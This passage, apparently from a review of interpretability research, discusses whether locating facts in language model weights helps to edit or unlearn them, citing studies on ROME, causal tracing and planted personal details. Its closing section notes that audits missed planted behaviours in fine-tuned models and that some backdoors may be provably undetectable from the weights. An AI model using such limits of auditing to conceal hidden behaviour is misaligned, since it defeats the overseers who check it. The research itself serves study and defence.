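Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the place where a reading locates a fact is not necessarily the best place to change it. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time. For a sentence about the Space Needle, the probability of *Seattle* was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, recovering half of the lost probability, those layers would have a tracing effect of 0.5.

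Hase and colleagues then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible change in every layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's poor results. Even so, the results show that ROME can overwrite a fact in almost any layer. A new answer written into one layer can override the old one even if the old one is still stored elsewhere. The emoticon edit therefore supports the reading it was based on, but it doesn't show that only those weights would have worked.

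Causal tracing reads activations. Overwriting a fact is easier than removing it, and later work has mostly studied removal. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found that effective unlearning does not depend on changing one particular set of weights, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. But Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, got better results by locating the MLP layers that look up an athlete's sport, as distinct from the later components that turn this information into an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to pick out the later components, and editing those leaves the stored information available to other routes.

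In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits to the lookup layers were more robust than edits guided by causal tracing. The original answer was less likely to reappear when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions, or when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and asked about the other half. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, reached a similar conclusion with vocabulary projection. They found output vectors that represent a concept and showed that ordinary unlearning hardly changed them. Directly removing the vectors did remove the knowledge.

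The researchers in these studies did not know for certain where the model had stored a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) controlled where facts were stored by planting them themselves. They further trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tested whether unlearning methods changed those weights more than others, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

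For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method was good at stopping the model from giving the addresses but scored 0.515, while a simple method given the right weights scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, models treated with the existing methods revealed more of the "forgotten" addresses than the model treated with the simple one. For phone numbers and driving licence numbers, however, the best existing method held up as well as the simple one.

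Knowing where a fact is stored therefore seems to help more with erasing it than with overriding it. The planted facts are artificial, though. They were scattered over random individual weights, so there was no neuron or head for a reading to identify, and an ordinary model might store a fact in many places at once.

### Failing to find a mechanism

A reading that passes these tests is evidence for a mechanism, but failing to find a mechanism is much weaker evidence that none exists. Even with neuron readings, a quarter of the audits of fine-tuned models missed the planted behaviour. Theorists have also proved that, if particular cryptographic problems are hard to solve, no efficient procedure can find certain planted behaviours, even with full access to the weights. Those hardness assumptions need rechecking as new attacks appear.
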